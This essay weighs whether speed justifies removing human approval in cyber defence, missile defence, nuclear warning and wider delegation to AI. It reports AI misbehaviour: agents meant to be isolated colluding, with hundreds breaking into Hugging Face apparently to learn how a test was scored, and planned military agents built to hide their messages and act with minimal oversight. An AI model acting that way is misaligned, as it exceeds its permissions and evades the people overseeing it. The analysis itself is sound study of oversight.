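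The author applies this argument only to a narrow class of decisions and separates actions that people can reverse, such as repairing one isolated system, from those they can't, such as a lethal strike. The author also argues that a reviewer who cannot check the work adds delay without adding safety. One example is Microsoft's use of American "digital escorts", who often did not understand the changes they entered into government systems on behalf of engineers in China. No fast opponent was involved, so the example shows that human review can be ineffective even without pressure to act quickly.

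### From published flaw to attack

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider run commands on the machine. When someone publishes such a flaw, usually with a correction called a patch, attackers write code that exploits it to enter unpatched machines. They then spread to other machines and steal or lock the data. The defender tries to patch before the attacker enters or, failing that, to detect the intruder and isolate the affected machines before the attack spreads.

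For the first interval, the Cipher Brief article relies on the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation. By the site's count, the average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The site projects that it will reach one minute by 2028.

In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026), a specialist who works on a rival commercial database, attributes most of this fall to problems with the data. The website defined its end point in one place as a confirmed attack and in another as the availability of attack code, which may exist long before anyone uses it. Few people systematically recorded attacks in 2018, when the series begins. For 2024, the site counted 320 flaws that attackers used before publication, while Jericho's database had 89. Jericho admits that proving this would require the site's raw data, and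 agrees that AI could greatly shorten the time needed to write attack code.

The forecast has further problems. The Zero Day Clock's stated method is to fit an exponential curve to the yearly figures, and a falling exponential curve always heads towards zero. The data also can't include attacks that haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers always exploit half of flaws after one day and the other half after two years. Flaws from 2018 would then show an average of about a year, while flaws from January 2026, counted in March, would show an average of one day, even though attackers' behaviour had not changed. StackHawk (2026), which sells security testing and accepts the trend, warns that 2026 is a partial year. It also reports that the median had already reached its lower limit by 2023, which is too early for AI-run attacks to be the main cause.

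On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, announced a coming patch for critical flaws, and they released it the next day. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026), the head of the network company Cloudflare describes thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

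Few of these attempts seem to have worked at first. Two days after the patch, the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attacks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* (2026). Attackers had to adapt the published code to each site's version of PHP and its other software. A site owner could probably take an hour to approve the patch safely, but a month might have been too long.

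Sometimes an attack comes before there is a patch to approve. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In early October 2026 an intruder broke into a fully patched Ivanti device, which gives staff remote access to a company's network. One of the three flaws in that attack still had no patch (SC Media, 2026, *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*), so removing the human reviewer would not have helped.

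### Weeks to patch

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, by the telecoms company Verizon, covers thousands of break-ins from November 2024 to October 2025. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). The US cyber defence agency, CISA, lists flaws that attackers are known to use, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them.

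SC Media's commentary *AI has outpaced the patching clock* lists the usual steps as detection, prioritisation, testing, approval, repair and verification, often spread across several teams. If approval takes ten minutes, removing it would shorten the 43-day process (about 62,000 minutes) by about one part in 6,000. In the earlier inequality, h + m ≤ W, the other steps (m) already exceed the decision window (W), so setting h to zero still leaves the defender too slow.

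Approval can take much longer if a patch has to wait for a committee. If the committee meets weekly, the average wait is three and a half days, or about 8% of the 43 days. That delay is worth removing, but a company can do so without automating approval, by giving one person on each shift the authority to approve patches.

According to older Google figures relayed by StackHawk, when attackers first exploited a flaw after its patch was out, they did so within a day in 12% of cases, within a week in 29% and within a month in 56%. A defender who patches in a month is therefore in time for 44% of these flaws, one who takes a week for 71%, and one who takes a day for 88%. Attackers have probably become faster since, which makes saving days or weeks more valuable but hardly changes the value of saving ten minutes.

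Advocates of automatic repair have a better argument from volume. Abbasi (2026) makes it in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys, which sells security software and gave Verizon some of its data. Counting each flaw on each machine as one instance, Qualys found 527 million instances of flaws on CISA's list in 2025, up from 296 million the year before. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27%. Abbasi concludes that extra spending on staff or tools will not close the gap and that machines must do the repairs, a service Qualys offers.

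Nobody can review 527 million repairs one by one, but a person can approve a patch for 10,000 identical laptops in one decision and let software install it. Abbasi's data support automating the installation much more clearly than removing the human approval.

Verizon claims in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours". But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to trouble keeping up with patches than to AI.

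CISA responded in June 2026 by giving staff at civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers use AI, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). Earlier rules had allowed about two weeks, according to Automox, which sells patching software. An agency that can't patch in time may disable the system or take it off the internet. A person can do that in minutes and reverse it later, so agencies don't have to choose between patching hastily and leaving the system exposed.

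### Minutes after a break-in

Once an intruder is inside, the intervals are much shorter. CrowdStrike (2026) says that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one case attackers began stealing data within four minutes. Elastic, another security company, found that attackers used stolen passwords and other credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. Mandiant reports that the median time criminal groups took to hand their access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

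All three companies sell defence against such attacks. The 22-second figure is also less significant than it seems, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so nobody needs to make a quick decision. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

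Even with some allowance for salesmanship, approval can be the slow step here. Suppose software raises an alert two minutes after a break-in and needs one minute to disconnect the machine. These times and the reviewers' times below are invented, while the eight and 29 minutes are the companies' averages:

| Who approves | Machine disconnected after | Before credentials are used (8 minutes)? | Before the attack spreads (29 minutes)? |
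|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst on duty, who needs 10 minutes | 13 minutes | No | Yes |
| Analyst woken at home, who needs 45 minutes | 48 minutes | No | No |

The tempo argument therefore holds for a company with nobody on duty at night. It also holds for credentials when someone is on duty, unless the analyst can decide within five minutes. Many companies can reasonably let software disconnect laptops on its own, because the user of a wrongly disconnected laptop loses perhaps an hour and someone can reconnect it. Wrongly disconnecting a hospital's patient records could hurt people, which is a reason to keep an analyst on duty at night for that server.

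The automatic response in this example also fails against the 27-second intruder. The defender has to limit in advance what an intruder can reach from one machine, which gives more time to decide. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* covers an alert of 30 November 2026 in which CISA recommended dividing networks into segments and giving each account only the access it needs. CISA also told organisations to name the people who may contain an attack, so that nobody loses time looking for someone with the authority.

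In many serious break-ins, however, the delay comes before anyone has an alert to review. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. These figures probably overstate the usual delay, because a company that isolates an infected laptop within minutes has little reason to call Mandiant. But a faster reviewer would not have helped the companies that did call.

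### What AI attackers have done

Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", because most still came from basic human and organisational failures. The best-known possible exception is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number.

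Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, often sending several requests a second. People still intervened at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so its users had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for most of this. If its account is accurate, the attackers worked at machine speed between decisions but kept a person in the loop for the important ones. Advocates of the tempo argument imagine a rival that has removed people altogether, so this case supports their first premise less strongly than they need.

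AI systems have since become much better at carrying out a whole attack. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. The institute thought the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no earlier model had finished it. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test is good evidence that AI can attack a poorly defended network without help, but it doesn't show how a defender with a human reviewer would have fared.

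Defenders have also had to deal with attacks by AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves) whose owners had not told them to attack. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

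The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents' pace and numbers support the advocates' description of what defenders face. But OpenAI was running a test, so an attacker's speed did not limit the time it had to check on the agents. The episode is at least as much a reason to worry about one's own automation as about an attacker's.

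By November 2026 CISA had responded to numerous incidents, though it did not say how many, in which attackers used AI to automate stages of an attack on American government bodies or critical infrastructure. It said these tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, using the same techniques and exploiting the same flaws as before. If that is right, existing defences still work, but organisations that attackers once had no time to target can no longer count on being left alone.

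### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

Automatic defence can also do more damage than most attacks. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates that describe new attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

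CrowdStrike explained afterwards that the new detection rules expected 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. An automatic checking program should have caught the mismatch but had an error of its own. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software in stages, but it sent these small updates to all customers at once to respond quickly to new threats.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed, and engineers could have stopped the release before it reached the rest. The other 99% would have had to wait an hour for the update. That delay matters, because an average intruder spreads in 29 minutes, but it would have hurt only customers who faced the newly covered technique during that hour and whose other defences missed it. CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for these updates and gave customers more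 control over when to accept them. Customers can still let Falcon block attacks without human approval, because the new delay applies to changes in its rules, not to each response.

### Army Cyber Command

In 2023 Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of US Army Cyber Command, compared automated networks to planes on autopilot and said running a network that way was "not scary" (Demarest 2023, *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities*). Her successor, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described a more cautious practice in October 2026: "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, Military Times). A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

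The command set up a team called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. The agents train for the same jobs as human staff and practise in a sealed-off copy of a working environment before people let them onto the Army's network. Human operators check their work daily. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports Eubank as saying that no agent had yet strayed and that the command would loosen the limits step by step. He also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics officer six months, which is about 90 times as fast, with people still checking. These are a commander's claims about his own programme, but if they are even roughly right, most of the gain in speed did not require removing the human reviewer.

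The Army wants to remove the reviewer from some responses. Its Project Griffin will develop agents that detect attacks on Army networks and respond on their own, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the aim was that a person "doesn't have to get on keyboard instantly" when thousands of automated attacks arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

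Pugh said the Army's existing detection software has a success rate of about 90%. He did not say how often it raises false alarms, and that rate becomes more important once an agent acts on each alarm. The Army has not yet decided which responses agents may carry out. Eubank thought the question would be whether people were ready "to let the agent actually take action".

The US Army is asking for much more independence in agents built for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents about a planned tool codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would enter an enemy's network, copy themselves to other machines, disable their targets and then erase themselves. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) quotes a requirement from the documents that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight".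 Operators could set beforehand what it attacks and where.

The documents suggest that the agents need this independence for stealth rather than speed. They are supposed to report back as little as possible and to hide any messages they send, since an outgoing signal could give them away. An agent that must stay silent can't ask for approval, much like a drone whose link is jammed. Experts told Biddle that such agents might pass through civilian systems, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. It is not known whether the Army has a working version, and the command did not answer his questions about preventing unintended damage.

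## Losses from slowness set against losses from one's own automation

The fifth premise of the tempo argument is that failures of one's own automation do less harm than slowness. Automation helped destroy two friendly jets over Iraq in 2003 and crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, but the crew of USS Stark held fire in 1987 and 37 sailors died. Which does more harm depends on how often threats are real, how much damage each kind of mistake does, and how many threats get through while a person checks.

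### How speed changes the threshold for firing

White's rule for predict-act machines applies to a crew as well. If p is the chance that a threat is real, Df the harm of a false engagement and Dm the harm of a missed threat, firing is better than holding fire when p is greater than

Df / (Df + Dm)

The rule assumes that the crew must either fire or do nothing, but a crew can often check first. Suppose a check always gives the right answer, but a share f of real threats get through while it is going on. On average, checking then costs p·f·Dm and firing at once costs (1 − p)·Df, so firing without a check is better when p is greater than

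Df / (Df + f·Dm)

A faster opponent raises f. The table gives the lowest p at which a crew should fire without checking:

| Harm of a missed threat | Slow opponent (f = 1%) | Faster opponent (f = 25%) | No time to check (f = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the harm of a false engagement | 99.9% | 98% | 91% |
| The same harm | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Ten times the harm | 91% | 29% | 9% |

If a missed missile would do ten times the harm of a false engagement, a crew facing a slow attacker should be 91% sure the target is a missile before it skips the check, but 9% is enough if the attacker leaves no time to check. So advocates of speed are right that a faster opponent can justify firing on much weaker evidence.

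However, the threshold never falls below Df / (Df + Dm). Once there is no time to check, a further doubling of the opponent's speed does not lower the threshold. A battery guarding an empty warehouse beneath an airline route belongs in the top row, so its crew should still be 91% sure before firing at even the fastest target.

A crew also learns less about an object from five seconds of radar tracking than from a minute, so p tends to fall along with the threshold. And a deadline can be false, as it was for the crew that shot down the Tornado. They should have based p on how often objects that Patriot labelled as missiles turned out to be friendly, but nobody had taught them to consider that.

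### The Patriot figures for 2003

Of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine were against Iraqi missiles and two were against friendly jets. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

Suppose human approval had stopped both false engagements but had come too late for a share f of the nine missiles. It would have saved 2·Df and cost 9·f·Dm, so it breaks even at

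f = 2Df / 9Dm

If the two harms are equal, the break-even point f is 22%, or two missiles out of nine. But the two shootdowns killed three people, an average of 1.5 per shootdown. If a missile that got through would have killed 15 people on average, it would have done ten times the harm of a shootdown (counting only deaths), and f would fall to 2.2%. That is a fifth of one missile out of nine, so approval would have been the worse choice if it had let even one through.

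The equal-harm figure depends most on the number of real missiles, and even a small change in the count shifts it. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the Defense Science Board's summary said that Patriots "appear to have" shot down nine missiles. If the true number was eight, the figure rises from 22% to 25%. Had Iraq fired ten times as many missiles, with the same two accidents, it would be 2.2%. In a third incident, which MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also describes, a Patriot radar tracked an American jet and the pilot fired on the radar. Requiring approval before launch would probably not have prevented that, because the pilot was reacting to the radar rather than to a missile.

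The assumption that human approval would have stopped both false engagements is generous. Patriot already had what its manufacturer, Raytheon, calls a "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but nobody used it in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile on their display and had no reason to refuse approval. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the accidents, complained of "unwarranted trust in automation" among the crews. If approval had caught each error only half the time, the break-even points would halve, to 11% and 1.1%.

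People also fire on the wrong targets, as the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg did. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20% of wartime casualties, and people presumably chose most of those targets without help from software. The 2003 record therefore supports automatic fire for a battery facing a raid of ballistic missiles, unless human approval is both quick and good.

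### Errors that repeat, spread or provoke a reply

The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but batteries running the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 batteries each have a 1% chance of misjudging a confusing track. If the errors are independent, one battery goes wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do so is less than one in ten million. If all 100 share the same software fault, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that they all fire at once. An air force can absorb the loss of one friendly aircraft far more easily than the loss of 100 in an afternoon, so the average does not reflect most of the danger.

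Dakota Digital Academy makes the same point about treachery. An Afghan soldier who turned on the American troops beside him did damage in one place, but an enemy who corrupts a networked system could turn every drone in it against its own side at once. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update shows how quickly an accidental error can spread through a network.

*Machine Failing* (2024) examines four military cases, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and traces part of the accident risk in each to choices that procurement officials and contractors made about software. In the Patriot case it blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors. A software fault of this kind is in every copy, however good the crew is. Human errors can be correlated too, since the Army put its Patriot crews through the same rote drills and taught them all to trust the system. But armies can vary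 people's training, and two crews can disagree about the same track, as the captains of Vincennes and Sides did.

An enemy can also provoke false engagements with false signals, as White warned. The enemy would time them to do the most harm, for instance beside an airliner or a hospital, so past error rates would be a poor guide to p. In an essay published by CSIS, James Johnson warns that such attacks, or simple false positives in unfamiliar conditions, could set off a spiral of escalation between the two sides.

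Scharre calls the worst version of this a "flash war." He told Rodriguez that the two sides' systems might interact so fast that fighting could escalate in ways people would struggle to control, and that a war, unlike a stock exchange, has no good way to call a time-out.

For automated replies to escalate out of control, the software must answer each attack with a larger one, and people must have too little time to stop it. Suppose each side's software answers an attack with 1.2 times as many drones as it has just faced. The number grows by 44% each round, once both sides have replied, so a single drone becomes about 1,470 after 20 rounds. Governments have almost three weeks to stop the escalation if a round takes a day, but only 20 minutes if it takes a minute. If each side answers with only 0.9 times as many drones, the fighting dies out at any speed.

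Most automatic weapons in service are on the safer side of this line. When an interceptor destroys an incoming missile, the enemy's machines usually have nothing to respond to, but they would if the system also fired at the launcher. Nobody has yet seen a flash war, and the evidence for it is mainly analogy with financial markets. A commander deciding whether to let a system counterattack without approval should still add the risk of one to Df, because the harm of a false engagement then includes whatever the other side's machines do in response.

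### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning is the extreme case, since a false engagement could start a nuclear war and leaders have only minutes to decide. On 9 November 1979 screens at American command centres showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Its National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. In Gates's account, an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. (Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 1980 instead.)

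Software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without the president aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the radars and satellites could have detected a real attack, but neither did. Relations with Moscow were also fairly calm, so officers doubted the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

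Seven months later the fault was a chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message that gave the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, so that they could tell the line was working. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed on 3 June, though the official accounts conflict in places:

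| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | The screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, shows two missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | The duty officer sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference that can include the country's top military officer |
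| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

On 6 June the false numbers returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again. The reconstruction concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". Officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers and took half an hour to dismiss it fully. That is good evidence that people follow a display and a checklist too readily. But they launched no weapons, and they could reverse every step. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts and to rely on people to catch them. An automatic system might have compared the screen with the sensors and cleared the alarm within seconds, but if it had relied on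 the screen alone, it would have had an apparent attack to respond to.

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how likely an attack already was. NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If the chance of a Soviet surprise attack in a calm year was one in 1,000 (an invented figure), about one such alarm in 2,500 would be real. In a week of crisis with a 10% chance of attack, an alarm would have a 68% chance of being real. If independent sensors that detect 99% of real attacks then showed nothing, that chance would fall to about 2%. A check that takes a few minutes is therefore most valuable in a crisis, when leaders are most tempted to skip it.

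In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. The AI Incident Database attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected from cloud tops.

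The common claim that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. He could not launch anything himself, several command centres stood between him and the leadership, and Soviet plans at the time apparently called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. If so, the plan to wait was a second safeguard.

Officials worried that each side's precautions might alarm the other. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The danger was similar to Scharre's flash war, but events moved at human speed and people had time to stop them.

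### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s it responded with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that Western writers call the Dead Hand. According to *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small command rockets if the system had lost contact with the leadership and detected signs of a nuclear explosion. The rockets would fly across the country and send launch orders to the remaining missiles. It is uncertain how much discretion the officers had, because Russia has not declassified the details.

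Perimeter automated part of a nuclear launch but reduced the need for speed. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. A false satellite alarm alone could not have set it off, because the system also required explosions.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States has less and less time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the country, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch. They suggest that the president choose responses in advance and that AI detect the attack, pick the matching response and order it. They point out that, unlike Perimeter, such a system would act on its own assessment of incoming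 weapons, so it could respond before anything had exploded.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, revised the idea five years later. The system would only advise in manual mode, but in a crisis the president could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy it was on. The article argues that a president who has thought through the options in peacetime would choose better than one with less than ten minutes and no practice. That is a good argument for practising, but a president could practise without turning on the automatic mode. The article also cites an American precedent for delegating in advance, a device on early B-52s that would detonate the bombs if the crew was incapacitated and the plane fell below a set height.

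One proposed safeguard against errors is to have several differently designed programs assess the data and call in a person whenever they disagree. If three programs each raise a false alarm in one case out of 100, and do so independently, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. But if a tenth of their errors come from a shared cause, all three will be wrong together about once in 1,000. A shared cause is likely because, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out to Field, any such program would have to learn from simulated attacks. Calling in a person also brings back the delay that the system is meant to remove, and an enemy could cause a disagreement by fooling one sensor.

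Even real data can mislead. Scharre described to Rodriguez VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as blood bank stocks. KGB officers earned credit for sending reports, so they filled the system with bogus ones.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that the decision window has shrunk so much. Hypersonic glide vehicles fly more slowly than ballistic missiles over long distances, so they give leaders more warning, though their targets are harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast have threatened Washington for decades. O'Brien is persuasive about glide vehicles, but a missile launched close by still leaves only minutes, as Lowther and McGiffin say. His better argument is that the president doesn't have to decide within those minutes.

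### Submarines and the time to wait

Launching on warning cannot stop missiles already in flight, so a country that waits mainly loses the weapons and command posts those missiles will destroy, and perhaps the chance to hit enemy missiles still on the ground. If a first strike could destroy all the country's weapons, that loss is enormous, because an enemy who knows this might be tempted to attack.

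Missile submarines hidden at sea change this. As long as the enemy cannot find them, enough weapons survive to make any attack suicidal, so leaders can wait for explosions, identify the attacker and decide hours or days later. In the threshold formula, Dm falls. Suppose, again as an illustration, that launching on a false alarm does 100 units of harm. If waiting would do 50, a leader should launch once the chance of a real attack passes 67%. If submarines reduce the harm from waiting to 1, the threshold rises to 99%. In the earlier inequality, W grows from minutes to days, without anyone having to decide faster than the rival.

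Horowitz made this argument to Field, saying that a secure second strike lets a country "absorb some of these variations in speed". Lowther and McGiffin list a more robust second strike first among their alternatives, but object that it means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. A dead hand would not save those people either, since it would respond only after the enemy had launched. Its main benefit is deterrence, which survivable forces also provide.

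Submarines still need an order to fire, and an enemy could try to kill everyone authorized to give it. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, aircraft that can keep the president aloft for longer, and letters of last resort, which tell a submarine's captain what to do if the government no longer exists. These letters delegate the decision in advance, but to a person who has time to check the facts.

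The pressure for speed continued after the United States had submarines at sea. In the late 1970s, it made launching its land-based missiles under attack an established option in its war plans. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought this weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming that an attack was real. Some defenders of the present system still hold that quick decisions are central to deterrence, as *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* does. That argument is more convincing for missiles in fixed silos at known locations, which an enemy can target, than for the deterrent as a whole.

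The same remedy works on a smaller scale against ordinary missiles. An air base that spreads out its aircraft and builds concrete shelters loses less to each missile that gets through. If these measures halved Dm in the harsher Patriot case, the break-even point would double to 4.4%, which is still less than half a missile out of nine. Shelters give a battery crew a little room for checking, but far less than the days that submarines can give a president.

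## Handing wider authority to advanced AI because rivals do

The strongest form of the tempo argument is that companies and states that keep people in charge will lose to those that hand areas such as investment, research or defence to advanced AI. A president with submarines at sea can respond late because the weapons will still be there, but a company that loses its customers to a faster competitor usually has no such reserve. No government or large company is publicly known to have handed over that much yet, so the evidence consists of arguments, invented scenarios and some figures that AI companies publish about themselves.

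### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing power. It says economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could end up in a similar position, living on taxes on AI profits instead of oil. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to shape laws and opinion, so people's loss of influence in one area would spread to others.

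Kulveit and colleagues cite competition to explain why anyone would allow this. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, so a company that insists on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. Work, by contrast, worried about a rival whose machines make faster but worse decisions.

Speed matters more in the "production web", a 2023 scenario by Critch and Russell that Kulveit and colleagues quote. In it, companies automate to work faster and prefer dealing with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. A supplier whose manager approves each order the next morning could then lose business to one that answers in a second, even if the manager makes excellent decisions.

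Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such measures to help only temporarily. The more value people lose by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they think intervention is still possible.

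*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a serious objection because the handover requires AI that can do nearly every job, and mass unemployment or a political revolt might cut off investment before such AI exists.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a reason to doubt that delegation always means disempowerment. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. An airline that lets software set its fares still chooses its routes and can switch the software off. But they also warn that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, for instance when they have too little time to react. Each handover should therefore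 be judged by whether someone can still change the goals before the damage is done.

### Forced to delegate, or choosing to

Kulveit and colleagues list other pressures besides rivalry. Even a government with no foreign enemies may want AI officials because they cost less, don't take bribes and don't challenge authority on grounds of conscience. Companies can copy software far more cheaply than they can train people. They also pay social security contributions for human staff but not for AI, a policy governments could change.

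One way to separate compulsion from convenience is to ask whether a company would delegate if none of its rivals did. Suppose that replacing its human decision-makers would save a company £8 million a year, and that keeping them after its rivals had automated would cost it £6 million in lost business. The result depends on how much harm the AI's mistakes do to the company:

| Yearly cost of the AI's mistakes | If no rival has delegated | If rivals have delegated |
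|---|---|---|
| £5 million | Delegates | Delegates |
| £12 million | Keeps people | Delegates |
| £15 million | Keeps people | Keeps people |

Rivals force the decision only in the middle row, where delegating loses £4 million and keeping people in charge loses £6 million. In the top row the company delegates because that is cheaper, even if it gives competition as the reason. An agreement among rivals to keep people in charge would therefore change the outcome only in the middle row. A law that made companies pay for more of the harm their AI does could also change it in the top row.

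Kulveit and colleagues would reply that one company's choice puts pressure on the next. They cite MacInnes and others, who write about competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The quotation describes the middle row well, but it does not show how many real decisions belong there. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sensibly treat competitive pressure separately from corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit, though an executive can blame a rival for either.

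### Delegation under rivalry in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises. It was their best guess at how events might unfold. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people in all areas, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

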